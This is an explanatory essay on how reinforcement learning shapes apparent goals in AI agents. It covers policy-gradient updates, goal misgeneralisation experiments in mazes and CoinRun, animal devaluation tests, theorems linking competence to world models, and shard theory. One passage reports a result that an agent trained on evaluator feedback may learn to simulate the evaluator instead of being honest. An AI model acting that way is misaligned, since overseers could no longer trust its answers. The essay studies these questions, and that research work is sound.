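# How learned goals in reinforcement learning agents relate to their internal concepts

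## How reward training produces an agent that seems to want something

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, known as an agent, acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a conversation, and a training process uses the scores to make small changes to the agent that make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used the method to build chess programs and to turn text predictors into chat assistants. The resulting agents often look purposeful. An agent trained by scoring it on reaching cheese in thousands of mazes will head for the cheese in a new maze, go round the walls and recover from a wrong turn, so an observer would naturally say that it wants the cheese. Researchers disagree about what inside the agent, if anything, corresponds to wanting, and about what it is made of.

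An agent chooses actions using its policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each available action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable values called weights. Reward is the number that determines which behaviour training makes more likely.

### One update, worked by hand

The smallest useful example has a single situation and two actions, left and right. The whole policy consists of two numbers, a preference for each action, and the preferences fix the probabilities:

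P(left) = e^(preference for left) / (e^(preference for left) + e^(preference for right))

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, analyse the standard update rule for problems of this sort, which is about the simplest member of a family of methods called policy gradients. After every action the rule makes two changes:

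- The preference for the chosen action goes up by step size × reward × (1 − that action's probability).
- The preference for each other action goes down by step size × reward × that other action's probability.

Say the step size is 1, the policy happens to pick left, and the reward is 1. The preference for left rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5, to 0.5, and the preference for right falls to −0.5. The formula now gives left a probability of 73%. If the policy picks left again and gets another reward of 1, the preferences move to about 0.77 and −0.77 and the probability reaches 82%.

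If the policy instead picks right on the first step and receives a reward of −1, the same arithmetic puts right at −0.5 and left at 0.5. This is the same policy that the prize for going left produced, so you can't tell from the two numbers whether they came from a prize or a penalty. Reward appears in the rule that changes the policy, not in the policy itself, so if someone switches the reward off after training, the agent behaves as before.

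In a neural network, the preferences are the final output, computed from pixels or text, and the gradient determines how much to adjust each weight to make the chosen action more or less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the maze experiments described below, follows the same principle but limits the size of each step and adds a critic, an output that estimates how much reward is still to come.

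### Reward as a cause of behaviour

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues against the common textbook statement that a reinforcement learning agent's objective is to maximise reward. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" rather than giving it a goal. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and argues that training will not in general produce such an agent.

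Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward as for reward itself, so it need not produce agents that seek reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. If the agent puts rubbish away in a blue room, it might in principle come to care about blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to care about reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that chiefly pursue genetic fitness.

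Mei and colleagues prove that their update rule finds the best policy in problems with a single situation, converging with probability one to the action with the highest reward. But the resulting policy is still a short list of preferences, with no representation of reward. The proof also relies on the policy sampling every action infinitely often, which no agent in a large world can do. Turner remarks that an AI that tried everything even once would quickly kill itself.

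The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Turner later added that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not learn a model of the world to plan with. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. PlaNet, an agent used as an illustration in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), is a clear example. It learns one model that predicts the results of its actions and another that predicts reward, then chooses its actions by searching for the sequence with the highest predicted total reward.

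Turner also withdrew the claim that policy gradients in general reinforce the computations that led to a reward. An update changes the weights in the direction that most steeply increases the probability of the rewarded action, which may not strengthen the computations that produced it. The safe conclusion is that a policy-gradient update does not install reward as a goal, and that what the agent comes to pursue depends partly on what its network was already computing when it was updated.

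### Features, concepts and correlates

When a network processes an input, each internal unit takes on a value called its activation. A feature is a pattern or direction in those activations that carries identifiable information, such as "there is a wall to the left". A concept is a feature, or a set of features, that represents one kind of thing across many situations and that more than one computation can use. Ngo and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a chess program trained by reinforcement learning, which learned a range of human chess concepts, including "king safety". King safety matters in positions that look nothing alike, and it affects both which move is best and who is winning.

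A correlate is something that occurs alongside the thing of interest. For example, a maze agent's target might always be a yellow line. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green light, so if nothing else in the training mazes is green, a unit that responds to strong green light will pick out the line in every maze, and an observer could easily label it a line detector. But the unit would respond just as strongly to a green gem and not at all to a pure red line. Examples from the training mazes can't reveal this difference, so finding it requires a test in which the line appears without green light or green light appears without the line.

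Turner suggests in a footnote to his essay why existing concepts might matter to learning. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily come to run from large furry animals in general, because the update can use an abstraction the person already has. Turner offers this as a belief about how networks learn and gives little evidence for it.

### What a network brings to reward training

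Small maze agents typically start reward training from random weights, whereas language models are first pretrained to predict text, with no reward involved. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of a model at this stage continuing the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. The model can produce the correct answer, but its output reads like a document, and nothing in it looks like an attempt to help whoever asked.

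Fine-tuning is further training of an existing network. Lambert describes three methods in current use: instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model the format for answering; preference fine-tuning, which adjusts style and other qualities that people can judge more easily than define; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some developers also use fine-tuning to shape the values a system will act on (Brown and Young, 2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*).

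The order of these stages affects what reward does. A randomly initialised maze agent has no concept of cheese when it receives its first reward, whereas a pretrained language model can already describe at length what neural networks are and how people use them, as Ngo and colleagues point out. The language model has probably read about reward as well, so a reward update could build on a concept of reward that is already in the network. This weakens the comparison with blue walls. Turner's essay conceded that its analysis had not covered pretrained models.

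### When two goals fit the same training

An out-of-distribution test puts a trained agent in situations that differ systematically from those it trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a simple one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in mazes where the only reward came from reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, which separated the color and shape that had always occurred together in training. Across 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

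If the designers had meant "line", this would be goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. The definition requires competence to exclude agents that simply break. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent, which was trained with a correct reward and learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner despite repeated penalties.

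Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing one of a list of possible rewards, or that it is following a fixed rule and pursuing nothing. If the first explanation makes the path more probable but the agent still earns little reward, they call it goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and failed when it started elsewhere. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

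Identifying which goal an agent has learned takes further work. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. That behavior fits "go right" and "go to the end wall" equally well, so they made the wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, but its critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall. The agent's policy and critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin from the same reward.

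More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises average reward across levels, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret, meaning the shortfall from the best achievable result. In grid worlds, current methods for minimising this regret were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimises it.

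*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. One of its results is that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

### What the agent chasing yellow had learned

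In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) challenged the description of the maze agent as preferring colour to shape. They noticed that the original software shrank each image before the agent received it, which erased lines about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They rebuilt the mazes without that flaw, using pure screen colours, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

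The agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the particular training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the split to how the network receives an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. A yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that relies on the green grid can't distinguish a green line from the yellow line it was trained to reach, and it can't see a pure red line on a black background.

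On this account, the typical agent had learned to approach something bright in one colour channel, with the channel determined by chance, rather than "yellow" or "line" as a person would understand them. The evidence is behavioural and incomplete. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. One agent ranked a green line above a red line and a red line above the yellow gem, which suggests that shape may have had some influence. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally outweighed colour.

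When two properties coincide, which one an agent pursues seems to depend at least partly on what its network can detect and happens to use.

Shah and colleagues state that their definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require any internal representation of a goal, and Langosco and colleagues' test uses only the path an agent takes. Behaviour alone may therefore not show whether an agent builds its goals out of concepts or relies on a mere correlate, and researchers have begun to look for goals inside trained networks, including a small one that seeks cheese in mazes.

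*Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme on how reinforcement shapes values, holds that a learned influence on behaviour cannot respond to a concept that the network does not represent. If that is right, what a network learned before reward training limits which concepts the reward can link to behaviour, unless reward training can also create new concepts.

Does an agent need a self-model, an internal representation of itself, to pursue a goal? The two-number policy has none. A maze agent must at least register its own position. A language model can write paragraphs about being an AI system, but those paragraphs might affect its later behavior or might only be text it learned to produce.

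## When a goal counts as represented inside an agent

Saying that a maze agent has the goal of reaching cheese can mean at least three things. It may mean only that the agent gets to the cheese from many starting points and finds another way when a wall blocks the usual one. It may mean that some feature in the network carries information about the cheese, and that changing this feature would change where the agent goes. Or it may mean that the agent predicts the results of its actions and picks the ones it expects to lead to the cheese.

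Robust behaviour, a steering feature and choice by prediction need different evidence, though people who write about goals often confuse them. An observer can establish robust behaviour by watching the agent, but identifying a steering feature requires an intervention inside the network. Establishing choice by prediction requires showing that the agent works out consequences before it acts and that the result affects what it does.

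### Thermostats, wall-followers and lookup tables

A thermostat wired to a heater and a cooler brings a room to 20°C whether it starts at 12 or 28, and does so again after someone opens a window. Its dial setting is also a simple steering feature, because it holds the target temperature and turning it to 23 brings the room to 23. But the thermostat makes no predictions. If an electrician crosses the wires so that the heat signal starts the cooler, the thermostat will keep chilling a cold room indefinitely. An agent that chose actions by predicting their effects, and corrected its predictions when they failed, would soon send the other signal. The dial setting isn't a concept either, since only one computation uses it.

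An agent can behave robustly without even a steering feature. In the discussion under the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, describes an agent in a maze with a hard-coded rule to keep its right hand on the wall. If all the walls connect, the rule takes the agent to the exit. Shah considers this agent somewhat goal-directed but finds it hard to see a model in it. The agent also has no feature for the exit's location that someone could edit to redirect it.

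The post also repeats Shah's example of two noughts and crosses players that play identically. One chooses its moves by prediction, searching ahead through the possible replies, while the other only looks its moves up in a giant table.

For anything much larger than noughts and crosses, a table with an entry for every situation would be impossibly big. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, another forum text, makes this point about machine learning models, which have limited memory. This is a good reason to doubt that a capable agent is just a table, but it doesn't show how much internal structure a given level of competence requires. Shah thinks there is a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed cognition.

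### The devaluation test

Psychologists who study animals face the same ambiguity. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. According to the textbook passage that prompted *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, preceding stimuli control habits, whereas consequences control goal-directed behaviour.

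The devaluation test separates the two. Experimenters first train the animal to press a lever for a particular food. They then devalue the food away from the lever, for instance by pairing it with a toxin, so that the animal can't learn that pressing now leads to something bad. Finally, they return the animal to the lever and deliver no food, which prevents new learning during the test. If the animal keeps pressing, the food's present value can't be driving the action, and experimenters conclude that it is habitual, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains. *Dopamine, psychosis and schizophrenia* describes a version with two actions and two outcomes, in which healthy subjects shift towards the action whose outcome has kept its value. The second action serves as a control, because a rat that was merely full or unwell would press less on both levers.

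*Repeated Exposure of Adult Rats to Transient Oxidative Stress*, which reports lever-pressing experiments, applies the rule strictly: behaviour that responds to devaluation is goal-directed, and all other behaviour is habit. The second half is questionable. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. If the food is still fairly appealing, a rat has good reason to keep pressing the lever.

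Habits are also harder to produce than the textbook contrast suggests. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments that failed to make people's behaviour more habitual through repetition. Many of the devaluation studies reviewed in *Expected Value of Control* also found that actions stayed goal-directed after extensive training. So a long history of reward doesn't by itself turn an action into a habit, at least in creatures that could already act on expected outcomes.

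The two-number policy fails this test because it has nowhere to record an outcome or its value. PlaNet, which searches for action sequences with high predicted reward, passes because an engineer could lower the reward it predicts for some outcome, and its behaviour would change at the next step without retraining.

The maze agent falls in between. It goes around walls it has never seen, which a fixed sequence of movements could not do, but experimenters have no ordinary way to make the cheese worthless to it. They can retrain it or edit its activations, but an edit that sends it elsewhere might have changed where it locates the cheese rather than whether it seeks cheese. Varying the route is a separate ability from responding to a change in the destination's value, and the definition of goal-directed behaviour as reaching the same outcome by varying routes covers only the first.

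### Planning towards a favoured outcome

Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to one of a favoured set of outcomes. Those outcomes are its goals. The thermostat, the wall-follower and the habitual rat do not meet this definition.

PlaNet might represent goals, since it chooses among sequences of actions by predicting their results. But Ngo and colleagues count outcomes as goals only if the reward model has learned robust representations of them, and they consider it unclear which representations PlaNet learned. If its reward model merely responded to brightness in one colour channel, PlaNet would be using sophisticated planning to pursue only a correlate of an outcome.

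A single network with no separate planning component could also meet the definition, if its weights and activations implicitly represented outcomes, predictions and plans. Ngo and colleagues say that how much existing networks do this is an important open question. They cite a simple car-racing environment in which agents trained only by model-free reinforcement learning still learned to predict the results of their actions. Prediction is only part of planning, because an agent must also use its predictions to choose actions, and it could make predictions without doing so.

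Ngo and colleagues suggest that the word "consistently" in the definition, strictly interpreted, requires the network to pursue an outcome even when it is of no further use. This would exclude instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only for the sake of something else. They recount an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows why this requirement is hard to apply. An agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key, and boxes outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered boxes in the test, the agent skilfully collected many keys it had no use for, although keys had begun as a means to opening boxes. We can't tell from this behaviour whether the agent had ever predicted anything about the keys.

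A language model shows a weaker version of the same pull. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed and the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Its success rate was 98.9%, so it was still pursuing the destination, but the key could have been either a minor goal or a distraction.

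Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why behaviour can't settle such questions. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with a different goal may behave as intended because doing so helps it reach that goal. They therefore trained probes, small models that read information off a network's activations. The probes recovered a coarse map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This makes a steering feature more likely, but a probe shows only that information is present. To prove that the model uses the information, researchers would need to change the activations and see whether the actions change.

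### Goals as models of how the world should be

A goal represented inside an agent could take different forms. Economists usually describe goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. In the forum essay *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo suggests an alternative called a goal-model. It is the same type of thing as a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be instead of how the agent thinks it is. Ngo borrows the idea from predictive processing, a theory in which beliefs and goals are both models that generate expected observations and actions.

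Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they can rank any two worlds but typically do so by simple features, such as how much people consume. A goal-model covers fewer outcomes in more detail. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to sensibly compare a 30% chance of one flawed cathedral with a 50% chance of another. Ngo compares the builder to a guided rocket, which checks whether it is on course and corrects itself without ever calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

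The comparison works less well when the target is far away. A school student who wants to run a major company can't get there by small corrections and has to select among plans by how likely they are to succeed. Ngo suggests that such selections may themselves serve to maintain a person's conception of who they are, which would involve a self-model. One commenter disputes the example, arguing that a student who can have only one career is still engaged in control.

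Another commenter offers decision transformers as a simple working example. These are networks trained to predict what happens in recordings of, say, video games. An engineer specifies that the player eventually wins and has the network predict the player's next action given that ending. The result is a decent agent that has no utility function and doesn't learn while it plays. But it picks the action a winner would probably have taken, which isn't always the action most likely to bring about the win.

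Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits to not knowing what a world model is. The essay includes no test for finding a goal-model in a network. But the idea bears directly on whether goals consist of existing concepts. If a goal is a description of the world in the same format as a belief, an agent can presumably want only what it has the concepts to describe, and its goals could use the same concepts as its predictions. If the goal is a utility function instead, the scoring could in principle depend on quantities that appear nowhere else in the agent.

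### Does competence require a world model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses without representing the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on this in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can query its policy can estimate, for every state and action, the chance of ending up in each possible next state. They call this set of estimated transition probabilities a world model.

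The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and never randomises. It also receives its goal and the history so far as inputs, which makes it very different from the cheese-seeking agent, whose goal, if it has one, is somewhere in its weights.

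The goals are built from a simple grammar. A basic goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals combine into sequences, which the agent must complete in order, and into alternatives, of which it need complete only one. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either make a series of repairs to a machine or go and alert an engineer. The depth of a composite goal, written n, is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

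The competence requirement is that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ at 0.1, an agent must manage 72% wherever a perfect one would manage 80%. There are no assumptions about architecture, training or rationality. Under these conditions the policy determines an estimate of each transition probability p, and the error of the estimate is at most

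√( 2 × p × (1 − p) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals, and for any δ below 1, a large enough n makes it arbitrarily small. But the error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. If an event has a probability of 1%, the error could be about 3 percentage points even for a perfect agent at depth 21, so competence at this depth doesn't require much knowledge of unlikely outcomes.

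### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The method behind the proof is to make the agent bet. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes, and the agent can always come back to the closed door and try again. An investigator who doesn't know the 30% sets a goal with two alternatives:

- step left now, and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes; or
- step right now, and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes.

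The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so its first step is effectively a bet on which alternative is more likely. The binomial distribution gives the maximum probability of success for each alternative.

| k | Left: at most k openings | Right: more than k openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | right |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | right |
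| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | left |

The investigator sets the goal with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, and records only the agent's first step each time. A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3 out of 10, or 30%. This estimate matches the true probability exactly only by luck. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21 (the opening step, then two basic goals per push), and at that depth the theorem guarantees an error of at most 14.5 percentage points. With a hundred pushes, the guaranteed maximum falls to 4.6 points. Nobody has to push the door, because the information comes entirely from the agent's choices between goals.

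A worse agent gives a less precise estimate. Let δ be 0.5, so that the agent need only achieve half the best possible chance. At k = 2 it may step left, since 38.3% is more than half of 61.7%, and at k = 3 it may step right. At k = 1 and k = 4 the odds are too lopsided for it to choose wrongly. It can therefore switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate anywhere from 20% to 40%.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent looks only one step ahead, so that every goal concerns the state immediately after its first action, even a perfect policy puts no limits on any transition probability. The agent needs to know only which action is best for each goal. If one button lights a lamp more often than another, the agent presses that button, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The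 thermostat and the two-number policy are both one-step agents, so the theorem gives no reason to look for a world model in either.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents given between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals built from up to 50 attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least experience to 0.034 with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence requirement. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to, so the experiment shows that the extraction works but isn't evidence that agents built without a model develop one.

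Later papers relax the assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over the betting goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. The limit is there because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its bets reveal nothing.

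Cifuentes also covers agents that can't fully see the state. Oddly, even an agent that sees nothing would have to know the transition probabilities. This is because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that when goals are about what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

### Information in a policy and concepts in a network

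None of this shows that a capable agent stores its world model in a form resembling human concepts. If a table listed the correct first step for each value of k, an investigator could recover the 30% from it as before, although the number 0.3 appears nowhere in the table and the table predicts nothing. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also argue that a network's activations must encode the model, because the policy depends on them. That seems right for the whole range of goals taken together. But recovering the model takes many queries, and on any single query the network only has to get one comparison right, so it needn't have a feature for how stiff the door is.

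The amount of information is also much smaller for an agent with a single goal. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) criticise the original theorem's class of goals as unnatural and consider a policy that is optimal for one fixed reward. If all possible worlds are equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly (number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits about the world, because every possible policy is optimal in an equal share of worlds. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of that world requires 1,900 independent probabilities. The cheese-seeking agent is closer to this case than to the general agents of the theorem, so its skill in mazes is weak evidence for a rich world model.

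The theorem also takes the division of the world into states as given, but an agent's concepts consist largely of how it makes that division. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. This fits the agents that chased yellow, whose training never required them to tell yellow from a strong signal in one colour channel.

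Finally, the theorem doesn't establish which goal an agent has. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems, planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure recovers a world model from a policy and a goal, so someone has to supply the goal. A good world model also doesn't guarantee a good goal. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model inside a planning agent is systematically biased, improving the agent's predictions of the world could make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

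## Shard theory's account of how goals attach to concepts

An agent can predict the world well and still have nothing it is trying to achieve, so something has to connect its predictions to its choices. Shard theory is an attempt to explain how reward makes that connection. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in a 2022 essay about human beings. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarized their view in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). According to the summary, they hold that human values are influences on decision-making, formed by rewarding events and activated by particular contexts. They call these influences shards.

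"Values" covers more here than moral principles. A liking for juice counts, and so does a fondness for one particular river.

Pope and Turner think the same account may apply to trained networks. A 2023 interview with Pope on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, introduces shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

### From random circuits to values

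Pope and Turner start by assuming that most of the brain's circuits begin in a roughly random state, at least locally, and acquire their content by learning. The genome can still fix which regions connect to which. Steven Byrnes, whose own theory of the brain shares this assumption, compares a newborn's cortex to an untrained image-recognition network. The network's designers have fixed the arrangement of its layers, but its weights are random, so it can't yet recognise a dog.

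The second premise is that the brain builds a world model by predicting what it will sense next and correcting its mistakes. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, gives the example of guessing what is at the edge of your vision before you look. Prediction provides constant feedback, while reward comes too rarely to train a capable agent from scratch.

The third premise is that the brain learns from reward. The genome does hardwire some reward circuits, which respond to simple signals such as sugar on the tongue. When one fires, the brain strengthens the computations that led up to it, so they are more likely to run again in similar circumstances. Udell suggests that the rule for choosing these computations could be very crude, such as strengthening everything that ran in the last 30 seconds except whatever was running just before that. When a baby gets a lollipop into her mouth, this rule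 strengthens the reaching but also any kick that happened at the same time. Over many lollipops, the kick gains little because it doesn't reliably come before sugar, while anything that helps even slightly persists. Udell therefore expects a simple agent to pick up many stand-ins for reward.

Finally, Pope and Turner identify values with the influences that survive this process. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile and a reward circuit fires. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. This biases later decisions in favour of the friendship, without a separate step that installs friendship as a goal.

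The premise about reward needs the most caution. Turner no longer claims it holds for policy gradients in general, and Udell offers the 30-second rule only as something the brain could plausibly be doing.

### From grabbing juice to planning for it

Pope and Turner trace how a baby comes to value juice. At first she has only a reflex to grab and drink juice when she sees it in front of her. The reflex does nothing when the juice is out of view.

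Meanwhile, she has learned a rough model of the room through prediction. Suppose the model includes juice within reach but behind her. If she happens to turn round, she sees the juice, grabs it by reflex and drinks. The reward strengthens the grabbing again, but it also strengthens turning round when there is juice behind her. Because she can't see juice behind her, this new habit has to depend on the concept of juice in her model of the room.

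After many repetitions, she also starts to use predictions about her own movements. If she predicts that a movement will bring a juice pouch into view, she makes that movement. Pope and Turner think this crude planning is easy to learn because it mostly relies on predicting the results of her movements, which she had to learn to do anyway.

By now the baby has other values too, and she can't turn towards the juice and a friendly adult at the same time. If she keeps switching between them she gets neither, so learning favours sticking to one plan. Pope and Turner describe the active shards as bidding for plans. A bid from the juice shard means that, while active, the shard raises the probability of the kinds of plan that led to juice in the past.

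The two-number policy described earlier can illustrate a bid. Suppose the baby can either turn round or go to the adult, and her liking for the adult adds 1 to the preference for going there. The juice shard adds 2 to the preference for turning round if her world model includes juice behind her, and nothing otherwise.

| What the baby's world model includes | Preference for turning round | Preference for going to the adult | Probability of turning round |
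|---|---|---|---|
| Juice behind her | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| No juice behind her | 0 | 1 | 27% |

She sees the same thing in both rows. The arithmetic is only an illustration, because Pope and Turner don't specify what form bids take or how the planner combines them.

At the end of this process, the baby almost has juice as a goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense, since she chooses actions by predicting that they will lead to it. But their definition requires her to do so consistently, and a shard affects her choices only in some contexts. A shard also doesn't do its own planning. If remembering juice has tended to lead to plans that produced juice, learning will strengthen that tactic, but it won't strengthen one that has never occurred. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one.

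### Shared features and private ones

A shard is part of a network, so it can respond only to what the network can detect. Udell describes shards as either sharing feature detectors or having their own. If they share detectors, the agent has a single world model, and the juice shard can use the same representation of a pouch as every other shard. If a shard has its own detectors, it has its own categories for the world, which affect behaviour only when that shard is active. These private features would not be concepts in the full sense, because only one computation uses them.

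Pope and Turner expect most values to attach to a shared world model. Their example of the baby makes this plausible for juice that is out of view, but the baby's initial reflex needs no such model, and learning may stop there. The rats keep pressing a lever after their food has lost its value, which suggests that reward can train an action without tying it to any represented outcome.

The maze agents that chased yellow had no separate training in prediction before reward began, and they seem to have stopped at a similar point. This fits shard theory, which assumes that prediction supplies the concepts, but it also shows how much the theory depends on that assumption.

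### Why the genome can't point to a concept

Turner argues that the genome can't detect thoughts about helping a friend. If it could, it could reward them directly, and most of shard theory's account would be unnecessary.

The argument begins with an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees by letting it learn a world model and then basing its goal on how many trees it believes there are. The engineer can't write the program that counts them in advance, because nobody knows before training which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. The genome has the same problem with a brain that learns its concepts from experience. It can't specify a connection from the concept of death to fear, because that concept has no predictable location in the brain.

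The genome can, however, use signals with fixed locations. The cells that carry signals from the eye are in much the same place in everyone, so the genome could build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. Turner concludes that the genome can't build circuits that detect when someone is thinking about their family, seeking power or dealing with a person of higher status. Any genetic influence on such values has to work indirectly, through the reward circuits and the way the brain learns.

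Yet most people come to care about their families. Turner and Pope infer that crude rewards acting on a learned world model must be enough to attach values to real things. This is largely why they treat human development as evidence about AI, since AI developers can't locate a network's concepts in advance either.

Turner thinks it implausible that concern for others comes from a hardwired circuit that looks for the concept of a person in a predictable place in the brain. Such a circuit might work if every brain learned to detect edges, then shapes, then people, each in about the same position relative to the last. But Turner argues that the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout. The circuit would miss the concept in their brains, so they should lack whatever concern for others it was supposed to produce.

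That reply deals with only one kind of detector, and Turner has become less confident about the general conclusion. In 2022, Turner's estimate of the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events varied between 3% and 8%. Turner raised it to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a technique that confines chosen parts of what a network learns to chosen regions of the network. If the genome can do something similar, concepts might form in roughly predictable places in the brain.

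### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that the genetic evidence contradicts shard theory. He cites a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. This means that, on average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation in a trait within the population studied. Growing up in the same family typically made little difference. Political values are about 40% heritable.

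Miller also argues that if genes supplied only a few reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up. But it often rises, and for intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

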